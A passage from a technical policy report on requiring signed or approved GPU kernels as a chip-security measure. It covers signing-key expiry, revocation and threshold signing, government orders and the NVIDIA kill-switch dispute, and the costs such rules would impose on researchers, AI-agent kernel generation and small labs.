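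If signing keys expire, kernels have to stay valid after the keys that signed them expire, or the signer would need to renew every signature each year or every three days. The usual solution is for a separate service to sign a timestamp recording when it received the signature. The chip then checks that this date falls within the key's lifetime. The chip doesn't need today's date for this check, so it also works on isolated machines. A thief with an expired key can't get a timestamp from within that key's lifetime. But the timestamp service has its own long-lived key, and a thief who stole both keys could backdate signatures.

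Expiry dates are also useful only if the machine checking the signature enforces them, and Windows waived them for old drivers. Matrosov and Pagani examined 21,610 firmware images containing one of Intel's security components and found an expired certificate in more than two thirds of them. They didn't consider this dangerous in itself, but it suggests that manufacturers pay little attention to expiry dates.

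Fox Tempest's certificates were valid for only 72 hours, as in the third row. Each one was almost useless to a thief, but the group applied for more. Short lifetimes limit the harm from a lost key, but they do little if the signer can be fooled repeatedly.

Giving each customer a separate key limits the harm from one theft but creates more keys to guard. PC makers differ in how many keys they use. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. Acer has fewer to protect, but if one leaks, far more of its machines need an update. Shared software would make separate customer keys less effective for GPUs. PyTorch's kernels run on nearly every customer's chips, so revoking the key that signed them would stop work almost everywhere.

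The last difficulty is replacing the root key. A signer can replace an ordinary key by signing the new one with a more senior key, but the root key's hash is burned into the chip's fuses and cannot be changed. That is why Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys protecting devices in 2025. A chip maker could fuse the hashes of several root keys at the factory and burn another fuse to retire one, allowing a few replacements over the chip's life.

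Revocation is slow even when no key has been stolen. In June 2026, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* warned that attackers could exploit several properly signed start-up programs. The remedy was to add the programs to a list of forbidden software on each affected computer. Matrosov and Pagani had earlier found that two official copies of this list differed, which left some machines open to a known attack for more than six months.

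### Orders to sign

Governments, as well as thieves, might want a signer's key. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted a version of Apple's operating system without that protection, so that it could try every code by computer. The FBI could perhaps have written this software itself, but iPhones run only software that Apple has signed.

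The government argued that its request covered a single phone, and the order let Apple tie the software to that device. Apple replied that once it had made the tool, courts would demand it repeatedly, and that no other government would accept a refusal. In late March, the Justice Department dropped the case because someone else had helped the FBI get into the phone. No higher court decided whether the government can force a company to sign software against its will.

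Whoever signed GPU kernels could receive similar orders. An intelligence agency might want a signature on a kernel that copies a customer's data out of a model, or a government might order the signer to stop approving kernels from a company it disliked. In the United States, some national-security orders forbid the recipient to discuss them, so the signer could not fight such an order publicly as Apple did. Huawei would face the same problem with the Chinese government.

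An order to refuse to sign a kernel is harder for outsiders to notice than a forged approval, because a refusal looks like a slow review, while a forged approval leaves a signed kernel as evidence.

### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, which it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A repost of a news article, aggregoctt's *Nvidia warns of disaster*, quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" that NVIDIA's chips could be located and shut down remotely. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of tracking, had been before Congress since May.

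NVIDIA answered within days in English and Chinese. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, denied that any such features existed and argued against adding them. He wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch is "a permanent flaw beyond user control", since hackers could find it too. When researchers discovered the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in CPUs, governments and industry worked together to remove them, and Reber saw no reason to add weaknesses on purpose. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He said functions such as remotely wiping a lost phone were different because the user controls them.

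His historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that it could listen in with legal authority. Researchers found serious flaws, and the public never trusted it. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T published in 1994, let users encrypt messages that the government couldn't read. Each message had to carry a data field that identified the key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so a user could find a false one that the chip accepted by trying about 65,000 random values. A kernel check could fail in a similar way, burdening honest customers while a cheating state got around it.

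Defenders of chip security rules reply that they haven't proposed what NVIDIA's statement criticizes. Transformer notes that neither the Chip Security Act nor location checks by signal delay require a kill switch or a backdoor. Such a check reveals neither the customer's data nor an exact address. Security specialists cited by TRT World also think location checks can be safe for customers. Similarly, if a chip recorded unsigned kernels but still ran them, nobody could use the record to stop the chip.

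This reply doesn't cover a chip that runs only signed kernels. The signer could halt a customer's new work by not signing its kernels, and if the chip also needed a renewable licence, the signer could halt it altogether by not renewing. Reber's parking brake is therefore a fair comparison. The defenders' best answer is that the control needn't be secret. A state that signs a treaty would know about the check and could examine an open design, as with the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed. But it would still have to worry about how the other signatories might use the check in a crisis.

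NVIDIA's practice is also less absolute than its statement. Its firmware key already gives it sole control over what the GPU's management processors run, and it used signed software to slow down mining on cards that people had bought. But the owner has to install new firmware, so NVIDIA can't use this key to turn off a distant chip whenever it chooses. NVIDIA has also made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

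Sales may depend less on whether the fears are justified than on whether customers share them. Transformer reports the argument that mandatory tracking could drive foreign buyers to Huawei, so that the chips would be well monitored but fewer people would use them. Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity when Transformer made the comparison, so the United States could probably tolerate losing those buyers for now.

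### Protecting the signer

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a secret key and never lets it out. Programs send it a hash, and it returns a signature. Using one would have prevented the thefts from MSI and Clevo, where the keys were in ordinary files. CERT/CC says platform keys were supposed to come from such a module. But the module signs whatever an authorised user sends it. A hacker who takes over that user's computer can get signatures without seeing the key, and so can a bribed employee.

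Requiring several people to cooperate deals with this. With RSA, the signature method NVIDIA uses for GSP firmware, a signer turns the kernel's hash into a large number m and raises it to a secret power d, keeping only the remainder after division by a public number. If two organisations hold secret numbers d₁ and d₂ that add up to d, each can compute its part separately:

m^d₁ × m^d₂ = m^(d₁ + d₂) = m^d

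The product is an ordinary signature, so the chip's check doesn't have to change. Neither organisation ever has d. Whoever first created d might have kept a copy, so the two should generate their shares jointly, using methods cryptographers have developed.

More elaborate versions accept any three of five shares. If each holder had a 5% chance of losing its share over some period, and the losses were independent, the chance that a thief could collect three would be:

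10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

That is about a fortieth of the risk with a single holder. Real losses might not be independent, for example if all five holders bought the same security module and it had a flaw. Signing can also continue if two holders are offline or refuse to cooperate.

Placing the key holders in different countries also protects against coercion. If the United States and China each appointed two of the five holders and both accepted a neutral fifth, neither country could sign a kernel alone or block one that the other three holders approved. If all five had to sign, a government could stop all new approvals by pressuring one holder.

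A public log of signatures is meant to expose secret approvals. The chip would refuse to run a kernel without proof that its hash was in the log, so a signer acting under a secret order would have to publish the kernel's hash. Someone would still have to notice the entry and object, and the kernel may have run by then. The log would reveal the signer's refusals only if the signer also had to publish every request with its date.

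None of these measures helps if the chip checks signatures incorrectly. Matrosov and Pagani report that Google's security team found AMD's CPUs had used an example key printed in a US government standard to verify updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how instructions work. This let Google forge valid updates without stealing anything from AMD. To catch such an error, outside experts would need to see the design of the check, which chip makers rarely publish.

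Auditors could also watch for neglect, which caused more of these incidents than skilled hacking. The review board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. An auditor with a list of active keys and their planned retirement dates would have seen in April 2021 that one key was a month overdue.

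## What would signed or approved kernels cost developers and researchers?

Developers would have to go through the signer every time they ran a kernel it had not yet approved. This would rarely affect those who use only the ready-made kernels that come with PyTorch or cuBLAS, but others produce hundreds of new kernels in an afternoon.

### How often developers need new kernels

A plain PyTorch program chooses from kernels that already exist. PyTorch offered 2,166 operations, according to *Flashlight* (2022). One operation can have many kernels, for example for different number formats, which helps explain why Pavlidakis and colleagues counted 27,987 kernels in PyTorch. PyTorch's developers could have all of these signed once per release, and people who use nothing else would never have to wait for a signature.

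Compilers that generate kernels make signing or approving kernels harder. Of the 547 kernels that Han and colleagues studied, 308 came from software built with TVM, an open-source compiler that writes kernels to suit a particular model. The software launched them only 609 times, about twice each. The dataset in *AMDKernelVault* (2026) includes about 18,000 PyTorch programs with the Triton code that PyTorch's compiler generated for them.

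Generated kernels can change whenever the model does. *Optimus* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes recommendation models that large teams of engineers, most of them apparently at Meta, constantly revise. Its tool merges small operations before PyTorch generates kernels for them, and in one case cut compilation time by more than 400 seconds. A few seconds of signing would hardly matter to a team that already waits several minutes, but it would matter more to someone trying out one small kernel. In *Trident* (2026), the first call of a kernel that flips the sign of each number in a table took about 0.42 seconds with torch.compile, including compilation. A one-second signing delay would more than triple that.

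Some new kernels have changed how the whole field works. Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others, produces a table of scores with one row and one column per token. With 8,000 tokens and 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation), the scores for one layer take up:

8,000 × 8,000 × 32 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

Older kernels wrote this table to GPU memory and read it back. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which computes the scores in small blocks inside the chip's fast memory and never stores the full table. It gives the same answer apart from rounding, but is much faster and needs far less memory. PyTorch included it the following year. If a government had frozen the list of approved kernels in early 2022, developers could still have computed attention, but they would have had to buy more GPUs.

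In February 2025, DeepSeek released several of the libraries behind its models. One of them, FlashMLA, contains kernels for the company's own compressed form of attention. Another, DeepGEMM, multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers. It compiles its kernels while the program is running so that it can build the matrix sizes into the code, which means no signer could approve those kernels in advance.

### Kernels written by AI systems

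Until recently, the number of specialists who could write fast CUDA code limited the supply of new kernels. AI systems are removing that limit. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents some PyTorch code, test commands and a short set of CUDA tips, and the agents wrote all of the CUDA. One of their kernels, for mixture-of-experts models, ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a widely used library of inference kernels. The best entry in the agent-assisted track of the same contest reached 1.68 times.

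Other results need more care because they depend on the baseline. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists AI-written kernels that were 200 to 400 times as fast as a PyTorch reference, which presumably nobody had tuned. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which describes models trained to write Triton, found smaller gains over PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, than over ordinary PyTorch. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports a "faster rate" over torch.compile of 100%, 100% and 92% on the three levels of the KernelBench benchmark. These figures are probably the share of tasks on which its kernels were faster, and they come from the system's own developers.

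For a signer, how these systems write kernels matters more than the speed. Many work by trial and error, according to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026). In *CudaForge* (2025), one agent writes a kernel, the system runs it on a GPU, and a second agent analyzes the result and gives the first feedback on what to change. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, 2026) describes a tool that accepts any PyTorch model and explores several lines of improvement at once. Most of the candidates are failures that nobody will use again, but each one has to run on a GPU before the system can rule it out.

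KernelBench has 250 tasks (*AutoTriton*, 2025). If an agent tried 20 candidates for each task, one pass through the benchmark would produce 5,000 new kernels. Twenty is an assumption, and some systems may need far more candidates.

### Four kinds of rule

Governments or companies could handle new kernels in at least four ways. The figure for logging is the earlier estimate for hashing a 200 KB kernel.

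| Rule | Who waits | Time for one new kernel | Main casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | Anyone who needs a kernel that isn't on the list | Until the next edition of the list | torch.compile, DeepGEMM, kernel research |
| Central signing | Anyone who produces a new kernel | About a second if a program signs it; hours or days if a person reviews it | Research, isolated machines |
| Each organisation signs with its own key | Almost nobody, once the signing server works | About 10 milliseconds | Small groups that have to run and protect the server |
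| Logging without refusal | Nobody, in practice | About 0.2 milliseconds | None, apart from some privacy |

A fixed allowlist suits finished products. *ExecuTorch* (2026) describes PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices. Developers can already include only the operations an app needs, which shrinks the code from megabytes to kilobytes. They don't need the other operations because the model is finished. A research lab is still changing its models, so it would constantly be asking for changes to the list.

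Under central signing, the delay depends on what the signer checks. A server that only checks who sent the kernel can respond in about a second. If reviewers had to understand each kernel before signing it, and each review took ten minutes, a lab that produced 5,000 kernels a day would need about 104 reviewers working eight hours a day.

An organisation that signs its own kernels avoids the network and the queue. At 100 signatures a second, its server would sign those 5,000 kernels in 50 seconds. But the rule would be useful only to an owner who cooperates.

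Logging adds even less overhead. Hashing 5,000 kernels takes one second, and the hashes take up 240 KB. The monitoring system by Lindenmeier and colleagues already records launches in this way, and a plain log would avoid most of the prototype's slowdown. Finding a kernel's record at each launch is also fast. In the system that Pavlidakis and colleagues built, the lookup took 557 CPU cycles, about 6% of the roughly 9,000 that the launch itself required.

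A log of every kernel launch would need more storage than a log of the kernels themselves. If a GPU launched 5,000 kernels a second and each record took 100 bytes, the log would grow by 43 GB a day, although most of it would be repetitive and easy to compress.

### A lab of 100 researchers

All the numbers in this example are assumed. A lab has 100 researchers, each of whom produces 50 new kernels in an eight-hour day, so the lab produces 5,000 a day. Each researcher waits for a signature before running each kernel and does nothing else in the meantime.

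| Signing delay | Waiting time per researcher per day | Waiting time for the whole lab per day |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
| One minute | 50 minutes | 83 hours, the working day of about 10 researchers |
| One day | The whole day, after the first kernel | All 100 researchers |

The one-second delay is a nuisance at most. The one-minute delay takes up about a tenth of the lab's staff time, and probably more, because 50 interruptions a day also break people's concentration.

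A one-day delay matters much less if the researcher can submit kernels together. Someone who wants to compare 50 versions can submit them all in the evening and run them the next day, so they wait only one night. But in kernel development, the result of one test usually determines the next change. Fifty steps that used to fit into a day would then take 50 working days, or ten weeks.

Programs can reduce the shorter delays. When torch.compile generates 300 kernels for a model, the computer can send all the hashes in one request and wait once. The signer also has to approve each kernel only once, however many GPUs run it, unless the machine code changes. A driver update can change it, and then the whole lab needs new signatures at the same time.

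The delay would slow AI agents more than it would slow people, because agents can work around the clock. An agent that tests one candidate a minute gets through 1,440 a day. A one-second delay per candidate would cut that to about 1,416, and a one-minute delay would cut it to 720. Four such agents would send the signer more kernels than the 100 researchers.

### What confidential mode already costs

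Nobody has tried requiring signatures on GPU kernels, but NVIDIA's confidential mode shows what happens when a chip maker closes off the paths into a GPU. The comparison is imperfect because confidential mode encrypts data and isolates the customer's machine. A signature check would do neither, so on its own it might burden users much less. But a check that relied on SEC2 to inspect launches might work only in confidential mode, and its users would then face that mode's restrictions too.

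Some of the burden falls on the people who write kernels. Release notes from August (NVIDIA, 2025) describe two modes for the H100 generation. In one, a confidential virtual machine can have only a single GPU. The other, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight, doesn't work there. Programmers use a profiler to see where a kernel loses time, as did the agents that Luo and colleagues used. NVIDIA's NCCL is also the only communication library it supports in Protected PCIe. DeepSeek built DeepEP on a different NVIDIA library, so a lab that wanted to use DeepEP in this mode would have to do so without NVIDIA's support.

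The notes list many more gaps. Neither mode allows GPUDirect RDMA, which large training clusters rely on to let network cards read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's usual functions for timing GPU tasks don't work either, and the company expects 11 of its own CUDA sample programs to fail.

NVIDIA lets developers start a GPU in a "devtools" mode that allows profiling, which Yang and colleagues had to use to take their measurements. A GPU in this mode fails attestation by design, so developers can't study their kernels on the chip while also proving to an outsider that it is properly locked.

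Some restrictions are temporary. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its newer confidential container system include Blackwell B200 servers with several GPUs in one virtual machine. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that a system with eight B200s works, and a reply explains that the chips encrypt the links between them in hardware at close to full speed. But every GPU in the server has to be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine with more than one GPU has to have them all. A university therefore couldn't divide an eight-GPU server into two protected halves, or keep two GPUs out of confidential mode for experiments.

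The slowdown is small for large jobs and much bigger for small ones. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings the company tested reached that level. The tests ran a language model with 397 billion weights on Blackwell chips, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%.

Yang and colleagues found larger losses on the H100, where they trained six image-recognition networks. Throughput fell by 24% on average when the GPU processed 64 images at a time, but by only 7.3% with 1,024 images. Kernel launches took 1.42 times as long on average, and as much as 5.31 times as long in one program. The first launch of a kernel was also much slower than later launches, which would slow researchers who keep changing their code. Kernels that share memory with the CPU took an average of 189 times their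 normal running time.

Software can adapt, but this takes work. FlashInfer, a popular library, chooses between competing kernels by timing them, and it had to switch to another clock inside the GPU because the ordinary timers didn't work. NVIDIA and its partners made that change, but a graduate student with an unusual program would have to adapt it alone.

### What happened on the iPhone

Apple has restricted new code on the iPhone since the App Store opened in 2008. The phone runs only signed code, and ordinary apps can't use JIT compilation because they can't write machine code into memory and then execute it. Apple made an exception for its own browser engine, which compiles the JavaScript on web pages as the code runs.

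The industry adapted to most of this. Unity, which many mobile games use, converts a game's code into C++ and compiles it before the developer submits the app. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours. Developers accept that wait because they submit a new version only every few weeks.

Programs that need JIT compilation did badly. The makers of Dolphin, which runs old Nintendo games by translating their machine code, said in 2024 that they could not bring it to the App Store because it needs JIT compilation. UTM, an app that imitates other computers, reached the store that year only in a version without JIT compilation, called UTM SE ("slow edition"). Apple required rival browsers to use its engine everywhere until March 2024, when a European competition law made it allow others in the European Union.

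The ban on run-time code left most developers unharmed, severely limited a few, and gave the platform's owner an advantage over competitors. It also made attacks harder, because a bug in an app is no longer enough to let an attacker inject new code.

The comparison has limits. An iPhone app is a finished product, while kernels in a research lab are experiments, and Apple lets developers run their own unreviewed apps on their phones. An interpreter slows a GPU less than it slows a CPU, so researchers without JIT compilation might lose less speed than UTM did. Apple also doesn't apply the rule to GPU code. An iPhone app can pass the source code of a new kernel to Apple's graphics software, which compiles and runs it immediately. Apple seems to have decided that controlling the compiler was enough.

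### Who would pay

Large AI companies could absorb most of the cost. They already run signing systems for other software, and a company with thousands of GPUs can afford a few engineers to maintain another. They also have the influence to get an urgent kernel approved.

University groups have fewer resources. A student may write kernels for three years and then leave, and the group's server may have no administrator. If each organisation could sign its own kernels, the group would have to guard a key properly or ask the university to sign, which would bring back the wait for approval. Many start-ups compete by running models faster than others, and central signing would require them to show the signer either their best kernels or hashes, which would at least let a rival who obtained them count the kernels the start-up had tried.

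Some small projects already avoid custom kernels because of much lower hurdles than signing. *Signatory* (2020), which describes a mathematics library for PyTorch, explains that its developers chose to build everything from PyTorch's existing operations instead of writing CUDA. They could not assume that users were able to compile CUDA code, and they found no practical way to distribute compiled versions for Linux. Each extra step, such as registering with a signer, would presumably lead more projects to do the same.

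Signing requirements have already hurt developers of open-source drivers. Starting with the second half of the Maxwell generation in 2014, NVIDIA's graphics cards accepted certain firmware only if the company had signed it. Without signed firmware, Nouveau, a free Linux driver written by volunteers, couldn't raise the newer cards' clock speeds, so they ran at a fraction of their normal speed. Around 2024, Nouveau began to use NVIDIA's GSP firmware, which solved the problem for Turing and later cards but not for Maxwell and Pascal. NVIDIA probably didn't set out to harm Nouveau, but a company that signs only its own code can harm other developers by neglecting them.

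Signed kernels would be even harder for these developers. Their compilers produce new GPU code on each user's computer, for example when someone installs a game. No volunteer project could sign all that code, and if a project published its signing key so that users could sign the code themselves, the signatures would be worthless.

Kernel restrictions aimed at AI would also burden scientists in other fields. OpenMM, a program that simulates the movements of molecules, writes part of its GPU code at run time to match the molecules and forces in the experiment. A fixed allowlist of AI kernels would stop OpenMM from working, and central signing would slow each new simulation setup.

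### Exempting small clusters

The usual answer is to apply the rules only to those with large numbers of chips. The US order in force until January 2025 also required reports about clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. A draft treaty published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would set a far lower limit and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

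The gap between the two limits is enormous. Running at 40% of top speed, as in the earlier example, a cluster would need this long to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 50 years |
| 256 | About 3 years |
| 1,000 | About 290 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |

Exempting clusters of up to 256 GPUs would free most university groups and many start-ups from the requirement, and would add little risk if the aim were to prevent training runs on more than 256 GPUs. The exemption would work poorly for a rule against dangerous fine-tuning, because a laboratory could train an existing model on nerve-agent data in a day on a small cluster.

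A chip can't detect how many others its owner has. If exempt chips accepted any kernel, the owner of 10,000 of them could declare 625 separate clusters of 16 and connect them later. The exemption would also need limits on the links between clusters. Even then, some owners could train over slow connections, as INTELLECT-1's developers did.

Exempting gaming cards would be simpler, and it would protect Nouveau's users and most hobbyists. But more companies would then buy AI computers built from gaming cards, like tiny corp's, to avoid waiting for their kernels to be signed.

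An exemption could also help the large labs. Their researchers could test thousands of kernels on a small exempt cluster and request signatures only for those they wanted to use on the big one. If they submitted 20 of the 5,000 daily kernels, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each could finish in a little over three hours. A one-day delay would seldom hold up a training run that lasts for months. The arrangement would work less well for kernels like DeepSeek's, which pass data between GPUs, because their faults may appear only when thousands of chips run them together.
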